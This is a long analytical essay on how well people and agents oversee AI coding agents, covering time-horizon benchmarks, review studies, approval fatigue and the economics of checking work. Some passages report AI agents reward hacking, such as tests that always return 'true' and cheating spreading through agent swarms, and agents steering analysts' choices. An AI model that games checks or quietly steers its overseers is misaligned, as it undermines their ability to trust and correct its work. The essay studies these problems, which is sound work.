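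The best reply is that an approver can make a real decision without understanding every line. Anthropic's course asks people to judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. The shop's engineer could answer both questions from a short summary and a test purchase, if the summary is accurate and the engineer is free to say no. The formula also supports careful checking where L is large. If a fault in the payment code could cost $5 million instead of $10,000, the same weak check would be worth $500, enough to pay for a full day's work. The engineer could reasonably approve changes to the shop's colours without close review and spend the day on the payment code.

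## How much long work agents finish without help

The shop's engineer can safely check most changes lightly only if agents rarely get them wrong. Benchmarks suggest that the best agents can now finish many tasks that take a person a week. But OpenAI's records of the work its researchers give to agents suggest that agents still fail or need help on most tasks of four to eight hours. The two sources measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

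### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects tasks, most of them in software, that have a result it can score. It times skilled people on them and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with two existing collections of tasks and 66 new short ones. For each model, METR fits a curve that can be written as

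P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

If an agent solves nearly every task that takes a person ten minutes, half of those that take four hours, and hardly any that take a week, its time horizon is four hours. The agent itself may need only twenty minutes for a four-hour task, so Choi's 25-hour run with Codex is not evidence of a 25-hour time horizon.

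In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A year later, the best models solved nearly all the tasks in the benchmark, which left few failures from which to estimate their limits. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered this forecast much too low.

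The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) revised the benchmark in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include this uncertainty. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

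A tenfold increase in human time doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some earlier progress was less impressive than it looked. Outside that range, difficulty rises by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase, so the flat stretch can't explain the growth in the length of tasks AI can finish from a few hours to a week.

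### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that it is becoming more difficult to tell how good they are. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

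A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. If the current 50% horizon is a 40-hour week and the faster trend continues, the horizon would reach a month of human work in mid-2027 and a working year in the summer of 2028. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would put today's horizon between 17 and 92 hours, but that would move these dates only about four months earlier or later. The forecast depends much more on whether the trend continues and applies outside the benchmark than on the exact horizon today.

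### From half the time to nearly always

At its 50% horizon, an agent is as likely to fail as to succeed, and few shops would accept those odds for their payment code. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate how much shorter a task must be for an agent to succeed more often. Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to go fatally wrong in each hour of a task, counting in hours of human work. Success then falls by half with every further h hours, as radioactive material decays with a half-life:

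P = 0.5^(t/h), so t = h × log₂(1/P)

An agent that finishes 40-hour tasks without help half the time would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, 90% on tasks of 6 hours and 99% on tasks of 35 minutes. Someone who needs near-certainty could give it only half-hour jobs.

Under the same assumption, checking work along the way reduces how much the agent has to redo. An agent that attempts a 40-hour task in one go needs two attempts on average, or 80 hours' worth of work. Suppose instead that a person or a good test reliably checks the result after every eight hours' worth, and the agent redoes any part that failed. Each attempt at a part succeeds 87% of the time, so the whole task takes about 46 hours' worth of work on average.

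METR's measurements don't quite follow this pattern. Its figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate would have given 44 minutes at 80%. The gap between the predicted and measured 80% figures was larger for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's February estimates, slightly higher than the one Cotra quotes, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, where Ord's assumption gives 4 hours 40 minutes. If the same ratios apply to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is between three and seven hours, rather than the 13 hours Ord's assumption gives.

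Agents therefore fail short tasks more often than the assumption predicts, and METR's fitted curves give them a better-than-predicted chance on very long ones. This is probably because length is only part of what makes a task hard. An agent might rewrite a large, well-tested program, which would take a person ten hours, then fail a twenty-minute job with an unfamiliar tool. Companies that learn which kinds of work their agents do well could get much better results than the averages suggest and save human attention for the rest.

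Neither calculation provides much evidence about 99% reliability. In a set of 228 tasks, a 1% failure rate would mean two or three failures, too few to show how reliability changes with task length. Nobody has measured the 35-minute figure, but it illustrates how quickly the length of task agents can finish falls as the required reliability rises.

### Tasks without a quick check

The benchmark suits agents because a program can usually check the answers. AI companies also train models on this kind of task through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that pass a check. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to recognise, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

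METR's November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said researchers need to do much more of this testing.

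It is hard to propose an evaluation that experts want to use, and many people's proposals would probably fail too. But earlier tests also found weak judgment. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried could solve, and the tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of its ability. It still sometimes misunderstood nuanced instructions. In a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't "fully and reliably" automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

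By September, METR (2026) had added more tests of this kind to its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. In one, called Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Another tests reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Choosing the wrong measure of success is especially harmful on a long task, because every later step works toward the wrong goal. An agent rewriting a shop's payment code might spend hours making the checkout faster when the owner cares far more about never losing an order. The code could pass all the agent's own tests and still not be what the owner wants. A person who looked at the plan after ten minutes would probably notice the mistake.

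### What happened when OpenAI's researchers delegated

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported figures on tasks that the company's research staff needed done. These tasks include many of the complications that benchmarks leave out. The staff include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of past work, to determine whether tasks had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain.

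Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Their help may have doubled the number of long tasks that succeeded, though agents might have completed some of those tasks without it.

The success rates are harder to apply to other work because they exclude uncertain outcomes. A program crash leaves a clear record, but it may be unclear whether an analysis succeeded if it rests on a doubtful choice. The rates therefore describe tasks with a recognisable result and are weaker evidence about the kind of judgment that METR tested in November.

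OpenAI's second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 18 November and gave the rates at which agents finished tasks without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could finish alone about one time in four had more than doubled in seven months. Ord's assumption that failure is equally likely in every hour fits these figures no better than it fits METR's. Under that assumption, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so a rate of 46% on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones, well below the 35% that OpenAI reported.

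Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models for users. If a researcher gave agents only these two kinds of work, increasing monitoring from a tenth of the tasks to four tenths would raise the average success rate from about 30% to about 47%, even if the agents got no better at either.

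Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September report listed monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. The report also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Changes in delegation could therefore have made the improvement look larger or smaller than it was. Success rates for the same kinds of task in each month would help show which.

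An intervention doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. The researcher may have learned something new, as Johnson did when the engineers asked for a single list, or may have been impatient. Some tasks that count against the unassisted rate would have gone well without the intervention. The rate still helps predict how much oversight people will do, because it measures how often they got what they wanted without stepping in.

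OpenAI's researchers still made most of the choices, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote between January and August. Agents were much better at working out why experiments failed. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with such problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. In interviews for the November report, which The Rundown AI summarises, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

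### Why real work looks so much harder

Ramez Naam thinks benchmark trends have badly misled people about what agents can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares those trends with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and converts each model's score into an expected METR time horizon.

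For the same models, the converted horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The best models available on 1 September had a converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which implies about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, so they leave out much of the mess of real work.

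Naam's article addresses the objection that the index may be the wrong measure. Converting from one scale to another adds error, but the gap remains without the conversion. METR's reported working week at 50% success would mean roughly three to seven hours at 80%, based on the ratios between METR's earlier estimates. That is still about 15 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. Naam responds by complaining that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible.

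Anthropic estimates that in August Claude was leading 26% of the company's work on developing AI, up from less than 1% six months earlier. As The Rundown AI explains, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates. Tests of public models give little sign of an enormous lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on Epoch AI's index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

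Impossible tasks, the last objection in Naam's list, could explain much more of the gap. Researchers often try ideas that turn out not to work, or ask for the cause of a fault that nobody can reproduce. These tasks may be recorded as failures even if no person could have done better. Benchmark designers, by contrast, normally choose solvable tasks.

A modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. An agent that fails at a constant rate and has a 50% horizon of ten hours on possible tasks has an 80% horizon of a little over three hours on those tasks. If 15% of all the tasks it receives are impossible, its 80% horizon falls to about 50 minutes. If 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% on tasks of any length. OpenAI's 12-minute figure might therefore mean that nearly a fifth of delegated tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, which would also explain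 why the figure grew so slowly.

A comparison at 50% is less sensitive to this problem. OpenAI's October rates suggest that its agents finished, unassisted, half of the tasks that would take a person a little over two hours. METR's figure of a working week is nearly twenty times as long. Naam is therefore right that people should not read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can leave to an agent unsupervised, although the ratios of 133 and 177 probably exaggerate the difference in ability.

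Better models will probably close some of the remaining gap, since agents still misread instructions and write faulty code. They will help less when a researcher changes the goal halfway through or has never written down what a good result would look like. Liang and Ho fixed the goal of each payment task in advance, and even an old model did well on some of the tasks. The online shop has no such test environment. If its payment migration would take an engineer six hours, and its agents do about as well as OpenAI's did in October, the engineer can expect to step in or redo the work about two times in three.

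## What human review catches and what it misses

An engineer who expects to step in on two tasks in three still has to notice which ones need it. People do this fairly well when they compare an agent's plan or finished code with what they wanted, but badly when they have to spot one dangerous command among a hundred routine ones. When an agent argues for one of several reasonable choices, people usually accept it. Approving every step may therefore add very little, but human review could be useful at a few chosen points.

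### How developers supervise agents

Anthropic has unusually good data on supervision because it can follow whole sessions of Claude Code. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

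The researchers think people change their method as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The researchers also mention other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so newcomers may have left the setting alone. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start.

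Many interruptions had causes other than mistakes. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. Claude Code also stopped with questions more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Some apparent human vigilance therefore depends on the agent stopping for input at the right times.

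Most of these turns were also very short. The median was about 45 seconds, and by January only about one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The intervention figure isn't limited to difficult tasks, so it doesn't show that people helped less with those. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers still stepped in on more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

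A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The study left out sessions that ran without a user present, so it probably overstates how much people decide across all agent work.

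People also pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic now offers to let a model make these decisions. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. This suggests that people read plans before answering, though 39% is not the rate of errors caught, because a user may reject a sound plan after a change of mind.

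Smaller studies help explain why. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers struggled to review agents' code and sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers call this "efficient, not perfect" oversight. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers supervise agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw diagrams of what they did. Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The researchers started from that account and ended up with seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update the reusable instructions.

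Park and colleagues then used these stages to analyse Reddit discussions, where developers described saving effort by planning more carefully, passing some of the supervision to other agents, and turning advice they kept repeating into permanent instructions. All three move human work away from the finished code. The 19 developers who drew their own stages had seen Sheridan's first, which may have made their diagrams more alike, and a 40-minute task gives little idea of how people supervise an overnight run.

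Developers don't seem to want constant involvement either. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was that subtle bugs would pass review.

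### What people approve without understanding

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers. In the survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand what a change is for without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% said they were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones.

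The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if review looks like a bottleneck. In the survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in their software delivery. The answers about understanding are harder to dismiss, since respondents were admitting to a weakness in their own work. The survey also found that 68% thought reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Only 22% said their organisations track how many defects reach users, so most of these organisations have little way of telling whether their reviews work.

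Public records show much less human review than the survey does. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 changes that agents proposed to popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that were reviewed, agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. People therefore left a recorded review on about 16% of all the changes. The true share is higher because some project owners read changes without commenting, and companies may be stricter than volunteers. Long runs may also get less attention than short ones. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, over 80% of long-running turns had little supervision.

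### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested human approval in a controlled experiment before it made automatic approval the default. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

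Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped. They caught only six commands that the check allowed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers also got worse as the session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The earlier example guessed that an engineer who no longer knows the shop's code would catch one fault in ten. On this evidence, that guess is reasonable for the start of the day, if the engineer is careful, but too high for the afternoon.

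The testers had less reason to care than most users do, because they were not working on their own projects and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. An engineer who knows the shop's database would probably look harder at a command that deletes customer records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic mode is safe. But its records of real use show a similar result. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work.

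Review is difficult partly because harmless and dangerous requests look alike. In *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, Fortin (2026) relays an Anthropic engineer's comparison with babysitting, in which a child who wants a juice box opened sounds as alarmed as one with a cut finger. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment if an engineer sees three such requests a week rather than three an hour.

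### What people and AI reviewers find in code

People are better at reviewing a finished change than at approving a command. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to judge agents' solutions to problems from a well-known coding benchmark. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so today's agents would probably do better. Some rejections were about the quality of the code rather than whether it worked, but the maintainers were clearly applying standards that the tests did not cover.

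People and AI reviewers also notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares them on 179 proposed changes for which human reviewers had made 447 classifiable suggestions. ChatGPT made only about 10% of the same suggestions, but it raised many other points, about 40% of which were meaningful. Each kind of reviewer would have missed much of what the other found, whereas the person added almost nothing to the automated check for dangerous commands. Anyone who reads a command that wipes a database can see the danger, but whether code suits a project depends on what the project's owners know about it. Newer models may overlap more with people than ChatGPT did here.

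Developers also act on human suggestions far more often, adopting 56.5% of code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). Over 95% of the agents' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while people also asked for explanations, discussed tests and passed on knowledge. A suggestion can be correct without being adopted, so the adoption rates don't measure accuracy, but they give an idea of how much AI commentary a developer has to sort through.

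Another agent can do the sorting, but it may treat every comment as an instruction. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested two Claude models that had one session to respond to an AI review by GitHub Copilot. On code changes with known violations of coding rules, the review did not significantly raise the share of violations that the models repaired. On changes with nothing wrong, each model made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. The models repaired significantly more violations when they received specific findings from an outside check. These results are a good argument for precise automated checks where the rule is written down, but a weaker one for expecting a general AI reviewer to raise quality.

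Giving a person an AI review to start from also has problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review programs with or without an AI review. Those who had one found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they didn't finish any sooner. They concentrated on the places the AI had pointed out and searched less elsewhere, so their reviews were not independent of the AI's. A company that wants two independent reviews could have the engineer read the payment code before opening the AI's comments, although few people would do this if the comments were already on the screen.

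*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code "provides no genuine assurance", because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. The LeadDev answers support this description of how many people review, but not the conclusion that review is worthless, since METR's maintainers rejected plenty of code that had passed its tests. Those maintainers had a close knowledge of the project and one job to do, and many reviewers at busy companies have neither.

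*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found that agents' changes generally did not introduce bugs significantly more often than people's. This is reassuring about agents, but it reveals little about how much human review helped. Agents may have written code about as reliable as people's, or reviewers may have removed the worst code before it was merged. To find out, researchers would have to merge similar changes with and without human review and count the bugs that followed.

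### Judgment calls

People may formally keep the final decision but let the agent make it in practice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to help evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The analysts had to make four choices about the analysis, such as whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent, and then recommend keeping or ending the programme. Each choice had two defensible options. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know this.

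On the four analytical choices, they sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The agent's opinion about the final recommendation had no statistically clear effect. But the earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers did not plan this prediction analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% result. Together, the results suggest that an agent can substantially influence a conclusion without arguing for it.

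Afterwards, more than half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

None of these analysts made a mistake by agreeing, because both options were reasonable. They also had no stake in an imaginary cooperative and may have thought the choice unimportant. But many decisions in delegated work are like this. If an agent recommends cancelling an order after a declined card and gives three good reasons, the shop's engineer may approve the rule without considering that regular customers would rather try again. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people do object when they already know what they want. They seem much easier to lead when they form their opinion while the agent is giving its own. An engineer could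 write down an answer before asking for the agent's, to at least see where they disagree.

### The skills that reviewing needs

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in factories and power plants where machines had taken over most of the control. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, leaving the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, so an operator who has only watched for years will be out of practice when that happens. The problem will probably be an unusual one too, because the machine handles the usual ones.

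Bainbridge added that even a motivated person cannot watch for rare events for much more than half an hour, which fits the finding that the testers missed more commands as their sessions went on. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant relied on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors would never have. Because the most reliable systems give operators the least practice, they might need the most spending on operator training.

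Anthropic's study of expertise gives some support to the first part of this argument, that the remaining human work is the hardest. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Users rated intermediate or higher reached a verified success in 28–33% of sessions, about twice the novices' rate of 15%. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts succeeded 15% of the time, nearly four times the novices' rate of 4%. Novices were also far more likely to give up. Knowledge mattered most when the agent was failing, as Bainbridge would have predicted. The ratings are partly circular, though, because Claude judged expertise by signs such as whether the user corrected it, and users who correct an agent well will succeed more often.

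The same study suggests that the necessary knowledge may not include knowing how to code. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knows how the accounts should balance can direct an agent without being able to program. But success was verified by evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. An accountant could confirm that a program works without noticing a security hole in it, so the small gap is better evidence about getting programs to run than about reviewing them.

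Evidence that AI weakens skills is still thin, but most of it supports Bainbridge. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, which is what a reviewer does. The best-known example of people losing a skill they already had comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics adopted AI, though other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop. Among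 the engineers whom Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 12 of 21 worried that their understanding of their code was declining.

Companies may also be training fewer future reviewers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Junior developers have traditionally learned to judge code by writing it and having seniors correct it, so a company that hires no juniors will eventually run out of seniors who learned this way. But AI may not be the main cause everywhere. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

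A shortage of reviewers is likely only if agents' work still needs review in ten years. If agents become as reliable as compilers, the loss of reviewing skill will matter little. But if they still need an expert once a month, companies will need expertise that people no longer gain through their jobs. Companies could respond as airlines do, by having people practise rare emergencies in simulators. A software team could give its engineers old incidents to solve without AI, but it would have to pay them for time when they produce no software.

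### Agents that check other agents

Agents might catch some of what people miss by checking one another's work. They don't get tired after 50 prompts, and a company can run as many reviewers as it likes, but the value of extra reviewers depends mainly on how independent they are. Suppose three reviewing agents each miss one bug in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bug in a thousand gets past all three. If half of each agent's misses are bugs that all three overlook, about one in twenty gets past, and a fourth reviewer that overlooks the same bugs would hardly help.

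Sumer Vaid (2026) found that agents can stop being independent when they see each other get away with reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. StrongDM's early agents did this when they wrote functions that always returned "true". Vaid's paper, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, describes 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

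Rejecting the cheat in front of the other agents gave little protection. A reviewer who catches the first cheat may assume the problem is over while the agents that saw it are already copying it. Vaid studied agents that do the work, and an agent whose only task is to look for cheating might behave better. The result is still a good reason to separate reviewer agents from the conversations of the agents they review, as the Claude Code team does with its second agent. It is also a reason for a person to check samples from across a large group of agents, since agents that share a habit will all treat it as normal.

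Agents are weaker still when no test can settle whether work is good. In TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and are scored on how often they agree with experts. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60% of the time, while the estimate for people was 77%. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang (2026) reran the benchmark in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

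People agreed with the expert labels on 77% of pairs, so they disagreed on nearly one in four. Their judgment here is useful but unreliable, and a single reviewer with a veto would sometimes block good work.

Another test, *rTaste* (2026), measures how well models rank their own ideas. An agent proposes five small, cheap experiments and ranks them before a separate agent attempts them all. The proposing agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but that is a low standard. On average, a team of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent of the same model.

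AI companies seem cautious about handing this kind of judgment to agents. As *rTaste* notes, METR assessed the risks from agents inside four leading companies and saw no sign that agents were deciding research direction or spending at any of them.

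## What oversight costs when agent work gets cheap

Human review can catch real defects and still cost more than it saves. As agents get cheaper, a company will notice that the person who reads the code costs far more than the agent that wrote it, and may cut back on review to save money. Whether that makes sense depends mainly on how often the work is wrong and how much a mistake costs. Cheaper agents hardly change whether a given piece of work is worth checking, but they greatly increase the amount of work to check.

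### When an hour of review pays for itself

Review pays when it prevents losses greater than the cost of the reviewer's time:

q × d × L > w × r

The left side is the value of a check, estimated earlier as the chance q of a serious defect, times the share d that the reviewer catches, times the loss L. The right side is the reviewer's hourly wage w times the hours r that the review takes. Suppose the online shop pays its engineer $100 an hour. The engineer spends an hour on each change and catches half of the serious defects, each of which would cost the shop $5,000. Review then saves more than it costs if more than 4% of changes have a serious defect.

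This condition doesn't depend on the agent's price. If the agent costs $50 per change, review makes up $100 of the $150 total, or 67%. If the agent's price falls to $5, review makes up 95% of the total, but each hour of the engineer's review still prevents the same losses. If 20% of changes have a serious defect, that hour prevents an average of $500 in losses at either price. A shop that dropped the review to save $100 would be $400 worse off per change, on average.

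Cheaper agents can still affect the decision indirectly. The shop could spend the $45 it saves on more tests, which might lower q, or the low price might come from a weaker model that makes more mistakes. Repairs may also get cheaper, which would be a small reason to review more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of this choice, includes the cost of redoing work after a person finds an error. If the engineer needs five hours to repair a defect, catching it saves $4,500 instead of $5,000, and the break-even defect rate rises to about 4.4%. If an agent can make the repair for $5, the break-even rate falls back to almost exactly 4%.

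In the same model, checks can be more or less thorough. A quick look finds the obvious errors, but finding the rest may require repeating calculations or asking an expert. Suppose the engineer's first half-hour catches 30% of serious defects and the second catches another 20%, and each half-hour costs $50. At a defect rate of 4%, the first half-hour prevents $60 of losses and the second prevents $40. The engineer should stop after the first half-hour, because the full hour only breaks even.

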